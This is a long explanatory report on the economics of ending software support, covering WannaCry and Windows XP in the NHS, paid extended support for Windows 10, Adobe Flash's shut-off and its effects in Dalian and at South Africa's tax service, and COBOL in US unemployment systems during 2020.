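These counts may not cover exactly the same equipment, but the NHS had clearly replaced most of its XP machines before WannaCry. Ordinary office computers were evidently not too embedded to replace within a few years.

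Both the National Audit Office and Smart report that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, and Smart concludes that this was "not an attack on unsupported software". Their evidence is enough to reject the idea that the NHS suffered mainly because of XP, but it doesn't show that an XP machine was safer than a Windows 7 machine. More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, so most infections would have been on Windows 7 even if both systems were equally easy to infect. Neither report gives the number of infected XP devices.

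Evidence from outside the NHS suggests that XP was harder to infect. The antivirus company Kaspersky Lab found that about 98% of the infected computers it detected worldwide ran Windows 7 and hardly any ran XP. The security firm Kryptos Logic tried to infect test machines over a network. XP contained the flaw, but WannaCry's attack did not work reliably on it and usually crashed the computer. A crashed computer can't encrypt its files or spread the worm, though staff would still have had to restart it, perhaps repeatedly. Despite these results, some NHS machines running XP did become infected.

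XP did contribute to the disruption through medical equipment, because it was built into some magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners and blood-test analysers. According to the National Audit Office, the manufacturers generally managed this software, trusts could not update it themselves, and the manufacturers' support was often poor. NHS England identified 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total, but did not say how many ran XP. That number excludes devices that staff had disconnected for safety. Smart describes cases where a scanner or analyser still worked but doctors could not see the results, because the machine with the viewing software was infected or staff had isolated it for running unsupported software.

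XP was far more embedded in this equipment than in an office computer. A hospital can replace a desktop for a few hundred pounds, but removing XP from a scanner requires the manufacturer's help or a new scanner. Disconnecting the scanner from the network protects it but also stops it from sending images to the doctors who need them.

Most infected machines were vulnerable because nobody had installed the March patch. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had sent out alerts about it in March and April. But it had no power to make trusts comply, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the computer security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. Smart writes that none of the 80 affected trusts had applied the patch, but this may be an overstatement, because the finding he cites concerns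 infected organisations and 46 of the 80 were not infected. Infected organisations could also have protected themselves without the patch by setting their firewalls to block the connections WannaCry used.

### What the XP patch could do

The XP patch came too late to prevent most of the damage in the NHS. Trusts had begun reporting problems on the morning of 12 May, and Microsoft released the patch after spending a day assessing the attack. The patch closed the flaw but didn't decrypt files, so it couldn't help anyone already locked out. It also didn't help the Windows 7 machines, which needed the patch Microsoft had released in March.

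The patch could stop WannaCry from infecting or crashing XP machines it had not yet reached. It still mattered after the researcher found the kill switch, because somebody could release a version of the worm without one, and the switch did not protect computers that could not reach its web address. Other attackers could also use the same flaw. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in late June 2017, exploited it. Nobody has published a count of the XP machines that the patch saved.

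The patch could help only where someone installed it. XP users had to find and download the right file, and several commenters on the Krebs on Security article had trouble doing so. One tried the patch for ordinary XP and was told that his computer had a different version of Windows. Hospitals could not simply install the patch on a scanner, so the NHS had to ask manufacturers to prepare and apply patches for infected devices.

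A free XP patch in March would have given operators two months to prepare. Some would probably have installed it, and Microsoft could have offered it at little extra cost. But operators with Windows 7 had a free patch throughout those two months, and many did not install it until the attack. They then moved quickly, and by the evening of Sunday 14 May, 3,486 GP practices had applied the necessary patches. By the following Wednesday, engineers had reinstalled and patched the systems of 95% of the infected practices, some of which they had to visit in person.

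## Whether an end-of-support date can be made to hold

Vendors can find it hard to keep to an end-of-support date. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014, then gave all XP users free patches in 2014, 2017 and 2019. The patches protected people who still relied on XP, but operators may also have learned from them that a Microsoft deadline isn't quite final.

### A deadline as a two-stage game

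Economists would treat this as a game, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. First, the vendor announces the date when patches will stop, and each operator decides whether to move to newer software. Then an outbreak like WannaCry hits the old software, and the vendor decides whether to release a patch to everyone.

Once an outbreak is under way, the end-of-support announcement can no longer persuade operators to move off the software in time. Suppose the vendor has already written the patch for customers who pay for extra support, so releasing it to everyone would cost 50,000, while refusing would cost 5 million in lost business. The vendor will release the patch whatever it said earlier, and operators can predict this.

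Now take an operator that would save 100,000 by putting off its move for a year. There is a 10% chance of an outbreak in that year, which would cost the operator 2 million without a patch and 400,000 with one. Staying therefore carries an expected loss of 200,000 if the vendor keeps its word and 40,000 if it doesn't. If q is the probability of a patch in the operator's eyes, staying is cheaper when

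100,000 > 200,000 − 160,000q,

which means when q is above 62.5%. An operator that believes the announcement moves, and one that is fairly sure of a rescue stays. Economists call a promise like the vendor's time-inconsistent, because the vendor gains by making it and later gains by breaking it.

A vendor is also more likely to break its rule when many operators stay. It would hardly do so for a dozen users, but XP may still have been running on 300 million machines in early 2015. Staying is therefore safer for an operator that expects many others to stay. With the same costs, the game can end with every operator leaving because none counts on a patch, or with every operator staying and the vendor issuing one.

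The result also depends on when the patch arrives. In 2017 the free XP patch came after most of the damage to the NHS. If a late patch cut the operator's loss only to 1.5 million, the expected loss from staying would be 150,000, and the operator should move even if it were certain of getting the patch. Waiting is much more attractive when the patch comes before any attack, as it did for XP in 2019.

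A vendor that will retire other products has a reason to refuse to extend support, because the users of those products will see whether it keeps to its date. But refusing causes problems immediately, and the benefit comes years later. The British government's technology chiefs vetoed another Windows XP support contract in 2015, but no outbreak was under way then. The NHS signed a new XP support contract a month after the WannaCry outbreak.

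### Whether a late patch rewards delay

The case against patching unsupported software rests on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. When a vendor patches software after the end date, operators come to expect that it will do so again.
2. Some operators who would have moved in time therefore stay.
3. While they stay, they are exposed to all the flaws the vendor doesn't patch.
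4. The damage from this extra delay is greater than the damage the patch prevents.

If all four are true, the vendor should refuse a patch even during an outbreak.

Operators plausibly learn from exceptions, which are widely reported. But an operator that waits for free patches goes without most of the fixes it needs. Two weeks after the free browser patch of May 2014, for example, Microsoft was again giving XP fixes only to paying customers.

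The claim that operators stay because they expect a rescue is much shakier. Many operators with Windows 7 had a free patch for two months before WannaCry and didn't install it, which looks more like neglect than calculation. Hospitals with XP inside their scanners couldn't have removed it without the manufacturer, whatever they expected from Microsoft. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) reviews the reasons organisations install updates, which include legal requirements, demands from business partners, fear of incidents, good tools and good past experience with a vendor's patches. It also describes overworked security teams that block an attack by other means because patching is more disruptive. A manager under those pressures may never have considered what a vendor would do in an emergency three years away. But a large organisation with a licensing consultant might well consider it, as did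 the firm that held out for a lower XP price in 2014.

Whether delay does more damage than a patch prevents depends on who suffers the damage, and people other than the operator suffer much of it.

### Harm to people who had no say

A machine infected with a worm attacks other machines, so its owner suffers only part of the harm from leaving it unpatched. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) describes how this leads to free riding. If a patch slows a processor, a user may rationally skip it and hope that everybody else applies it, which would make the network safer without slowing the user's own machine. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (2019) likens insecure products to a tragedy of the commons, in which people damage something they share because each suffers little of the damage. It cites a study in which fewer than 40% of users had fixed a security problem two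 weeks after being told about it.

The best reply to the moral hazard argument is that refusing a patch also hurts people other than the customer who failed to upgrade. When an insurer won't pay for a careless driver's own dented car, the loss falls on the driver, but a vendor that refuses a patch also harms the patient whose hospital cancels an appointment and the firm whose computers catch the worm from a supplier.

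The timing also favours releasing the patch. Suppose releasing it today would prevent damage worth 2 billion, and an outbreak just as bad has a 10% chance of hitting the next product the vendor retires. If refusing today persuaded every operator of that next product to leave on time, it would prevent 200 million of expected damage. The vendor would have to retire ten such products before refusing prevented as much damage as the patch. Operators who stay on retired software also risk ordinary break-ins, so persuading them to leave prevents somewhat more damage than this, but the case for refusing still depends on operators responding very strongly to what the vendor does.

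Third-party harm doesn't make delay acceptable, though, because operators who don't bear that harm put off migration for too long. It seems sensible to release the patch in an outbreak but make delay expensive beforehand. *Selling a Single Item* mentions changing users' incentives with discounts for those who behave securely and fines for those whose devices attackers take over.

Microsoft's exceptions for XP partly follow this logic. In 2017 and 2019 it released free patches for flaws that could let a worm spread from one machine to the next, but it kept charging for routine fixes. The free 2014 patch fits less well, because to exploit that flaw an attacker had to get each victim to open a malicious web page.

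Vendors are subject to moral hazard too. A flaw in an old program is the vendor's mistake, and *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* points out that when attackers exploit a faulty processor, the user suffers rather than the manufacturer. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) reviews economic models of this problem, including one in which a software monopolist decides whether to release a program earlier with more defects and spend more on patches later. A vendor that could stop patching at will would have less reason to find those defects before release. All of this is theory. A direct test would compare how quickly operators left products whose vendors had made exceptions to end-of-support dates with how quickly they left other products.

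### Charging for delay: Windows 10

Paid extended support is a compromise between refusing patches and giving them away. Operators who need more time can buy patches to protect their machines, and a price that rises every year gives them a reason to move off the old software.

Windows 10 is the largest current example. Microsoft launched it in July 2015 and ended support on 14 October 2025. Organisations could then buy security patches for $61 per device for the first year. Microsoft's *extended security updates* states that the price doubles each year for at most three years, which brings the total to $427 per device. Three years of patches for Windows 7 had cost $175 ($25, $50 and $100), according to ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate*. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and licensing, reported that schools pay far less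 for Windows 10 patches, starting at $1 per device.

An organisation that joins in the second year must also pay for the first, so it pays $183 at once. This stops it from saving money by joining late, but some incentive to gamble remains, because an organisation that joins only if an outbreak comes will pay nothing if none does.

The effect of the price depends on the machine. Many PCs can move to Windows 11 free of charge, and for them even $61 is a good reason to do it. Others are too old to run Windows 11. If a replacement costs $800 and lasts five years, each year of use costs $160, so keeping the old PC is cheaper at $61 or $122 and more expensive only at $244. A hospital scanner that costs $1 million and lasts ten years costs $100,000 a year, and no price on Microsoft's list would make the hospital replace it early. ServerNews' *ESU на носу* (2026) reports that Lansweeper, a company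 that helps organisations keep track of their computers, expects the doubled price to push some owners into PC replacements they had kept postponing. But Lansweeper believes that for most machines still on Windows 10, paying is cheaper or easier than replacing the hardware they are tied to.

Microsoft gave home users easier terms. It originally offered them patches at $30 "for one year only" (Microsoft, *Cost and coverage*). In June 2025, it began letting them avoid the fee by backing up their PC's settings to Microsoft's online storage or spending 1,000 points from its loyalty scheme (Microsoft, *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365*, 2025). In the European Economic Area, users only need to stay signed in to the PC with a Microsoft account, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*. One enrolment covers up to ten PCs.

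On 25 June 2026, Microsoft extended the consumer scheme by a year, to 12 October 2027, at no further charge to people who had already enrolled. It said this would give customers more time to move to a new Windows 11 PC. A memory shortage was raising PC prices at the time (James, 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). Microsoft did not wait for an outbreak, so the two-stage game describes only part of the pressure on a vendor. A vendor may also extend support just because customers can't afford to move.

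Microsoft announced the change by adding an editor's note to its year-old blog post and editing its support page. Bissett (2026), in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*, admits that his website, which tracks such dates, kept publishing the old one on several pages for 76 days. The dates for organisations have not changed, and their last patches are still due in October 2028.

### The first year after Windows 10's deadline

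The deadline did prompt many people to replace their computers. Worldwide PC shipments rose 8.2% in the third quarter of 2025, and the research firm Gartner attributed much of the growth to the replacement of Windows 10 machines, according to CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026). A year later, sales of Windows licences to PC makers were down 27%, partly because many customers had already bought a new machine. Operators would not have hurried to replace their machines if they had been sure that Microsoft would back down.

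When the first paid year ended in October 2026, the price for organisations doubled to $122, while home users already in the scheme stayed enrolled without paying again. Phonandroid's *Windows 10 n'est pas tout à fait mort* (2026) reports that the update of 13 October went only to enrolled machines and to special long-term editions of Windows 10. The month before, Microsoft had fixed a record 966 flaws across its products, by a count Bissett cites, and attackers were already exploiting two of the Windows flaws.

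Estimates of how many PCs still run Windows 10 differ widely.

| Source of the count | Date | Windows 10's share |
|---|---|---:|
| StatCounter, from visits to websites | September 2025 | 43.78% |
| Figure reported by Hale | July 2026 | 16.9% |
| StatCounter, from visits to websites | September 2026 | 27.77% |
| Steam, from gamers who agree to a survey | October 2026 | 21.11% |
| Steam, from gamers who agree to a survey | November 2026 | 20.28% |

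StatCounter's figures, the ones usually quoted, are estimates from a counter installed on more than a million websites, and Microsoft publishes no figures to check them against. Hale (2026), in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*, also reports that the average Windows 10 device has about three times as many open vulnerabilities as a Windows 11 device. The October figure from Steam, an online games shop, comes from Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026), which warns that the results vary with who chooses to take part. The November figure comes from IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). Most gamers are home users who could get the second year free, so their behaviour is weak evidence of the higher price's effect.

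Microsoft counts more than 1.4 billion active Windows devices. If between 16.9% and 27.77% of them still run Windows 10, that is roughly 240 to 390 million machines, about as many as ran XP nine months after its support ended. These counts don't show how many of the machines get patches. If a worm spreads through PCs not enrolled in extended security updates, Microsoft will have to decide, as it did in 2017, whether to release a free patch for a system it no longer supports.

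The decline of Windows 7 suggests what may happen when paid support ends. It ran on 24.9% of Windows PCs when free support stopped in 2020 and 9.6% at the end of the third paid year, according to TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026). Two months later it ran on 3.7%. The way StatCounter samples web traffic probably explains part of that sudden fall, but the fall is consistent with organisations keeping Windows 7 until they could no longer buy patches.

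### Rules on support periods

Governments can regulate the vendor or the operator. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from 11 December 2027, mainly regulates the vendor. It requires manufacturers to support most products for at least five years and to tell buyers when support will end, so buyers will find it harder to claim that a deadline surprised them. Vendors will also not be able to end support early by offering a new version that needs new hardware.

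The Act makes support last longer and the end date easier to find, but it sets only a minimum. Vendors can still patch a product after the published date, so operators who expect them to do so can keep expecting it.

The US directive on edge devices, issued by CISA in February 2026 and already in force, puts the duty to remove unsupported devices on the operators, in this case federal civilian agencies. An agency that has to remove a device anyway gains nothing by hoping for a late patch, so the deadline no longer depends on whether the vendor keeps its word. Private companies' customers could do something similar. *To Patch or Not to Patch* suggests that powerful firms could write patching requirements into supplier contracts, if they understand the danger that a supplier's unpatched systems pose to them.

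## Adobe Flash, the built-in shut-off and the Dalian rail depot

Windows XP and Windows 10 kept running after Microsoft's deadlines, so operators could ignore them. Most Flash Player users could not do the same when Adobe retired it. Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020, and twelve days later Flash content stopped working on computers around the world. The shutdown surprised staff at a railway depot in Dalian, a port city in north-eastern China, and officials at the South African tax agency.

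### What Flash was and why Adobe retired it

Flash Player appeared in 1996, according to the Indian news outlet NDTV. It usually ran as a web browser plug-in, an added component that handled files the browser could not open itself. In its administration guide, Adobe (2020) describes these files as ranging from simple animations and advertisements to complete applications that exchange data over the internet. The public knew Flash mainly from games and online video, but organisations also built internal tools with it. Adobe tells administrators in the guide that they may need to install the player because a colleague has built a Flash application "for business use".

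Adobe announced Flash's retirement in July 2017, in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content*. It explained that open standards such as HTML5, the current language of web pages, now offered many of the features plug-ins had pioneered. Others put more weight on security. Fortune (2017) wrote that Flash had frustrated people for nearly two decades with its bugs and frequent updates, and NDTV notes that Google and Microsoft had to fix some of its vulnerabilities on their end. The two explanations are compatible, since a plug-in with many flaws is hard to justify once browsers can do its job.

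Adobe promised security patches until the end of 2020, which gave customers almost three and a half years to convert their content. It planned the retirement with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The browser makers among them mattered because a Flash application needed a browser that would load the player, and they were dropping support on their own schedules. Apple's Safari, for example, stopped loading Flash in September 2020.

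In 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop updating and distributing the player, but it did not mention blocking the copies people already had. Critics later pointed out that Dalian and South Africa had had more than three years' warning, which is true of the end of support. Notice of the block came later, though its date was in the guide by 9 December 2020.

### How the block worked

Adobe built the block into the player before the deadline. Starting with the June 2020 release, an administrator could give the player an allow list of web addresses from which it could load content. The list was optional at first. From 12 January 2021, after Flash's end of life, it was on by default and the setting that turned it off no longer worked, so a player with an empty list loaded nothing.

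The code was already on the computer, so Adobe didn't have to send a command on the day or know that the computer existed. A recent copy would presumably stop even on a machine that had since been offline for months. A copy from before Adobe added the block would keep working, even on a machine connected to the internet.

Administrators could make exceptions by adding addresses to a configuration file. If a company had a Flash application for booking holidays on its internal network, one line with the application's address would keep it running while the player blocked everything else. The line could name a single file, a folder or a whole site, but Adobe ruled out patterns broad enough to allow every website. The list had no effect in a browser that had removed Flash. Adobe "strongly discouraged" anyone from using the list after the end of support, because it would no longer patch the player.

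Businesses that still needed patches could buy them from HARMAN, Adobe's distribution partner. HARMAN also offered to convert Flash content, or to build a separate program that loaded only the content a customer specified.

The allow list had a preview mode, in which the player loaded everything but recorded whether the list would have blocked each address. A company that left it on for a month or two would probably have discovered most of the Flash applications its staff used. But somebody had to know about the mode and turn it on, and the other warnings were easy to miss. In October 2020 Adobe began showing users a prompt to uninstall Flash, but not where administrators had turned off automatic updates, as many had. According to the guide, users of the ordinary player would see no error message once the block was active.

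### Twenty hours in Dalian

Most of what people know about what happened at Dalian comes from the depot. On 15 January it published a minute-by-minute log of its repairs, written like a military thriller, on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and publishing service. The log spread quickly, and many readers asked why the depot had not prepared. The depot then deleted the log, but a copy survived on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. TechNode, which reports on Chinese technology, translated extracts from the log, while HotHardware's *Adobe Finally Kills Flash* relied on a machine translation of the copy.

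According to HotHardware, the block took effect at midnight Greenwich time on 12 January, 8:00 in Dalian. At 8:15 a station reported that an internal website had stopped working. Staff used its Flash pages to see the train schedule and the order of the cars in each train. Other stations called with similar reports over the next half hour. The Drive's *Adobe Flash Shutdown Halts Chinese Railroad for Over 16 Hours* gives a figure of up to 30 stations and traces it through a Chinese blog to a statement by the regional railway company.

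The technicians found the cause by making phone calls and searching the internet. TechNode's translation gives the time of this discovery as 8:16, implausibly soon after the first call, so the exact times may not be reliable. The technicians then connected to the affected computers remotely and apparently replaced Flash with an older version. The pages came back around noon but failed again around two o'clock, and the log entry for 14:11 reads, "Once again, we cannot use the printer."

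The staff divided into a hardware team and a software team. The software team took an older version of Flash from a backup, which HotHardware describes as a PC that had been kept offline. By 10 p.m. the team had restored most of the computers from backup, but automatic updates disabled Flash again. The first lasting success came at about 1:10 a.m., when the pages at Wan Jia Ling station started working. At another station, staff replaced the hardware. The last station was back to normal at around 4:30 a.m., just over 20 hours after the first call.

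There is little evidence that the restored Flash was a pirated copy, as several reports claim. TechNode's extracts mention a backup "GHOST system", and Ghost is a well-known program for copying whole disks. TechTheLead's *When Adobe Ceased Flash Player Support It Unknowingly Stopped A Chinese Railroad* seems to have mistaken the word for the name of a pirated version of Flash. The depot more likely restored a copy of software it had installed itself, whether or not the licence allowed it.

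The depot could probably have restored its pages much sooner. The old version of Flash worked in its browsers, so they evidently still loaded Flash. If so, adding the internal website's address to the configuration file on each computer should have been enough, and the computers could have kept the newest Flash with all its patches.

### Whether the trains stopped

The story became famous for the claim that the end of Flash had stopped a railway. *As Adobe Flash stops running, so do some railroads in China* (2021), in the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily, reported a citywide collapse. The depot later replaced the log with a short statement denying this.

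| Account | Trains | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| HotHardware, from the machine-translated log | Did not run, because staff could not keep them moving safely | Internal website on every PC in the network |
| Apple Daily | Complete shutdown in Dalian for up to 20 hours | Staff could not view operating diagrams, put trains in sequence or plan shunting |
| The depot's later statement | Ran normally throughout, as did dispatching | Several newer computers showed errors |

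The Drive and TechTheLead also wrote that the railway had stopped. The Drive cites Apple Daily and TechTheLead follows it closely, so neither adds much independent evidence. Apple Daily does not say how it knew of the shutdown, and its date for the end of Adobe's support is off by a day. HotHardware's version depends on a machine translation of railway jargon. TechNode's reporters made their own translation. They write that computers lost access to the local dispatch system but do not report that any train stopped.

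The depot had an obvious interest in playing the incident down. Its claim that the problem affected several newer computers is hard to reconcile with two teams working through the night at a number of stations. The claim could still be partly true, since older computers may have had a version of Flash without the block. A 20-hour railway shutdown in a city of 6.7 million people would have stranded a great many passengers, yet none of these articles quotes one or names a cancelled train.

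It is well established that Flash pages used for planning train movements failed on the morning of 12 January, and that the depot repaired them in about 20 hours by going back to an older version of Flash. The number of computers that failed is uncertain. The trains probably kept running while staff worked without the pages, perhaps by telephone and on paper, but no independent account confirms that either.

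### South Africa's tax forms

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) knew about the deadline but misunderstood it. Many of the forms on eFiling, its tax return website, needed Flash. Some stopped working on 12 January, when SARS had closed its branches because of the pandemic and was directing everyone to the website. Six days later SARS (2021) apologised to taxpayers and admitted that "we erred in our interpretation that the functionality would continue" after support ended. SARS had expected Flash to keep running without patches, as Windows XP had.

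SARS had planned to convert all the forms to HTML5 and had started with the taxes that most people pay. The work was slow because thousands of rules governed the forms' fields, and SARS had to test each new form before taxpayers could use it. It had scheduled the rest for 2021. By the time Flash was blocked, it had converted 44 forms and had six left, according to BusinessLive's *Nothing very flash about Sars's eFiling tech* (2021).

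For those six forms, SARS released its own web browser on 24 January, as it announced in *Update on Adobe Flash player issues* (2021). The SARS Browser could run Flash but opened only two SARS websites, which kept users away from malicious Flash content elsewhere. It came from a supplier that Adobe recommended, presumably HARMAN. At first it ran only on Windows, and in February SARS was still promising a version for Apple computers within a week. Taxpayers with Macs who needed one of the six forms had to borrow a Windows computer or hope that the new version arrived before the extended deadline for returns, 15 February.

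Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, told BusinessLive that the workaround was clumsy and dangerous. Security researchers knew of no unpatched flaw in Flash at the time, so the immediate danger was small, but it would have grown as people found new flaws. Coenraad Human, a software engineer, estimated that a private company could have rebuilt the site in 12 to 18 months. His employer sells that kind of work, but even double his upper estimate would have fitted within Adobe's notice period.

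SARS finished converting the forms by December 2021, when it sent users a letter telling them to uninstall the browser (SARS, 2021). It had already planned to convert the remaining forms that year, so the block may not have been what made it finish.

### Finding dependents by cutting them off

Shutting off a program quickly reveals who depends on it, but only after they have lost it. In Dalian, the first call came 15 minutes after the block took effect, from people whom three years of announcements had apparently not reached. Adobe's preview mode could have revealed many such users without interrupting their work, and a few short, planned outages in 2020 would have reached even operators who never read the guide.

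The shut-off also shifted the burden of delay towards the operator. Outsiders bear much of the harm when an operator keeps running unpatched software, but once the software stops, the operator has to deal with the problem itself, as the depot's technicians did all night. That seems fairer, but in South Africa the shut-off also harmed outsiders. SARS had to build a workaround and apologise, while taxpayers, who had never chosen Flash, lost days of access to forms that the law required them to submit.

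The block was probably good for most people. By 2021 few websites needed Flash, and many of the remaining copies were useless and gave attackers a way in. The block disabled those copies with almost no harm to their owners. But it applied equally to a forgotten browser game and a railway's planning pages, unless an administrator had made an exception beforehand.

A built-in shut-off date also changes the two-stage game between vendor and operator. Unlike Microsoft during WannaCry, Adobe had no decision left to make when the date arrived. To relent, it would have had to produce a new version without the block and get it onto the affected computers. That difficulty should make the vendor's promise more believable, but the promise only influences operators who know about it. The depot seems not to have known about the block, and SARS believed that support would end but didn't realise that a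 shut-off would follow.

### Old copies and the Chinese edition

The depot got round Adobe's block with one old copy of Flash. Others could do the same, because Adobe could take down only its own download pages. A blog post on the community site of SAP, a business software company, advised readers to install Flash before the end of 2020 and then use the allow list to get round the block. Its writer added on 22 January 2021 that Adobe's downloads seemed to have gone but that trustworthy copies were still available elsewhere. Adobe warned that unauthorised downloads were a common source of viruses.

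Mainland China also had an official way to keep Flash. Adobe had said in 2017 that it would retire the player faster where unlicensed and outdated copies were circulating. But in *Update on Flash Player EOL* it named a Chinese company, Zhongcheng, that would distribute and maintain Flash on the mainland beyond 2020. Many Chinese companies and government bodies still used Flash. China already had its own distributor by then. *Adobe's 'Partner' 2144 in China has suspicious malware actions* (2018), a user's post on Adobe's forum, dates the arrangement with a partner named earlier, 2144, to February 2018.

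Zhongcheng's edition still worked after 12 January, according to BornCity's *China Flash Player shipped with malicious Adware*. So the Dalian technicians could probably have downloaded a maintained version of Flash instead of restoring an old one. Perhaps they didn't know about it or didn't trust it. Slashdot's *Flash Version Distributed in China After EOL is Installing Adware* (2021) reports that the security firm Minerva Labs found a valid copy of Flash in the Chinese installer, along with a component that regularly opened browser windows full of advertisements. The forum user had complained of unwanted advertisements in 2018.

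Keeping an old copy can leave an operator less secure than if the vendor had never built a block. The copy has to predate the block, so it lacks all later patches, and the operator has to turn off automatic updates to stop the block from returning.

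## COBOL and the unemployment claims of 2020

No single company controls the programming language COBOL, so nobody could set a final date for it as Adobe did for Flash, whose player it controlled. Organisations have therefore kept COBOL programs running for decades. In the spring of 2020, tens of millions of Americans lost their jobs and claimed benefits from state governments, more than half of which still processed claims with COBOL. Many payments came late, and COBOL got much of the blame.

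### COBOL and mainframes

COBOL, short for Common Business Oriented Language, dates from 1959. Its designers wanted business staff to be able to follow a program, so its commands resemble stiff English, such as ADD OVERTIME TO GROSS-PAY. It is good at processing long files of records and calculating exact sums of money, which is most of what a benefits program has to do. Navarrete (2026), whose *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* is the main study of what COBOL cost during the pandemic, accepts that the language can perform the same tasks as any modern one.

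Government COBOL programs usually run on a mainframe, a large central computer built to process high volumes of transactions reliably. Manufacturers still sell new mainframes that can run old programs, so a "40-year-old system" may be 40-year-old code on fairly recent hardware. Agencies have also added newer parts around the old code. In New Jersey, claimants applied through a web application that an outside consultant had built in 2004, and a COBOL system more than 40 years old processed their claims, according to NASCIO's *NJ Digital Experience Agency Program Solutions* (2025).

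These programs have grown as benefit rules changed. Wisconsin's had about 8.6 million lines of code in 2020, after some 50 years of additions.

### From claim to payment

Unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers part of their former wages for a limited time. The states run it under federal rules. Suppose a restaurant in Newark lays off a cook. She files an initial claim online, by phone or at an office, naming her recent employers and explaining how she lost the job. If she files online, the website sends her answers to the mainframe. A program there looks up the wages her employers reported for an earlier period, usually about a year, and checks that she earned enough in jobs the insurance covers. It then calculates her weekly benefit. The state pays her for each week she confirms that she is still out of work.

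If something doesn't match, perhaps because the restaurant reports that the cook resigned, the program sets the claim aside for an adjudicator, a staff member who decides disputed claims. She may therefore be waiting for a web page to load, for someone to answer the phone, for an adjudicator, or for the mainframe, which is the only one of the four that runs COBOL.

This worked well in ordinary times. Before 2020, states made nearly all payments within 21 days, according to *What did and didn't work in unemployment insurance during the pandemic* (Boesch, Lim and Nunn, 2021).

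### The surge

New Jersey received about 9,000 unemployment claims in the week ending 14 March 2020, according to Government Technology's *As Unemployment Claims Spike New Jersey Seeks COBOL Coders*. It received 155,815 the next week and 206,253 the week after, according to the New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *New Unemployment Insurance Claims Top 362K for Past Two Weeks* (2020). The last figure is about 23 times the first.

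Before 2020, the national record for new unemployment claims in one week was 695,000, set in 1982. In the week ending 4 April 2020 Americans filed 6.6 million, and the total for three weeks passed 16 million, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported. Continued claims, which people file to keep receiving benefits, rose from 2 million a week in February to 30 million in May and June, according to *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a chapter published by the Brookings Institution. New claims stayed above the old record every week for the rest of the year. Some people filed again after hearing nothing about an earlier claim, so the backlog increased the number of new claims.

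Governing's *Antiquated Computer System Hobbled by Flood of New Jobless Claims* describes how people in New Jersey encountered jammed phone lines, error pages and a stalling website. On 4 April the governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers with COBOL skills. According to The Register (2020), he predicted that a later inquiry would ask "how the heck did we get here when we literally needed cobalt programmers".

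WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* points out that Murphy did not explain what the COBOL code was doing wrong. Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey Pleas for COBOL Coders for 40-Year-Old Mainframes Amid Coronavirus Crunch* reports that at about that time, half of the 362,000 claims from the previous two weeks were still unpaid. Many of those claims were not yet late, because a first payment counts as prompt if it arrives within 21 days.

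Connecticut and three other states were already recruiting COBOL programmers for a joint project. Some retired programmers returned to work, but Navarrete writes that there were not enough of them. Even a volunteer who knew COBOL would have had to learn New Jersey's program, with its decades of amendments to the state's benefit rules, before changing it safely.

### New programmes to set up in weeks

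States also had to change their systems during the surge in claims. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law that Congress passed in late March, created three new programmes for them to run. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance excluded. Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation provided 13 extra weeks of benefits. Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation added $600 a week to every recipient's benefit until the end of July.

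Boesch and colleagues report that half the states first paid the $600 supplement within 17 days of the law's passage, but half took more than 38 days to make a first payment under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. The supplement was easier because states could add the same sum to payments they were already making. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance also covered people such as self-employed drivers, who had no employer's wage record, and the states' software had been written to check that record. Texas took 16 days to start the programme, while Kentucky, which still used COBOL, took 77.

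The supplement was a flat sum largely because of the software. Many policymakers and economists wanted to raise the percentage of lost wages that benefits replaced, but state systems could not make that change quickly. With the flat sum, a worker who used to earn $400 a week and qualified for $200 in benefits received $800, twice her old pay. Someone who used to earn $2,000 and qualified for $500 received $1,100, or 55% of former pay. Boesch and colleagues report that benefits ranged from less than half of former pay for the best-paid recipients to more than three times former pay for the worst-paid.

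The supplement cost $442.3 billion, including a later version that paid $300 a week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?*. Congress designed the programme around what old state systems could be made to do.

### Comparing 28 states with 22

Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, tried to measure what the old systems cost. Every state once used COBOL to process unemployment benefits, and 28 of the 50 still did in 2020. He uses the language as an easily observed sign that a state has not modernised its system, which might also have a confusing website, no version for mobile phones and more work for staff to do by hand.

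Navarrete identified the COBOL states from officials, news articles and information from the national association of state workforce agencies. He classified 26 of the 50 states from news articles, which is a slight worry because reporters were more likely to ask about COBOL where payments were failing. But only two states would change groups under the association's definition of an antiquated system, and he gets similar results with that definition.

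He then looked at daily credit and debit card spending, using data that cover about 10% of US card purchases. He compared each state's seasonally adjusted spending with its level in January 2020. If old systems delayed benefits, people who had lost their jobs would have less to spend, and so would the owners of the shops they used.

His method, called two-way fixed effects, compares changes rather than levels. If spending fell by 10% in COBOL states and by 7% in the others, the 7% would be the fall that everybody experienced and the remaining 3 points would be the extra fall in COBOL states. With 50 states and 335 days, the equation is

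spending = state effect + day effect + β × (COBOL state after 13 March) + controls + error.

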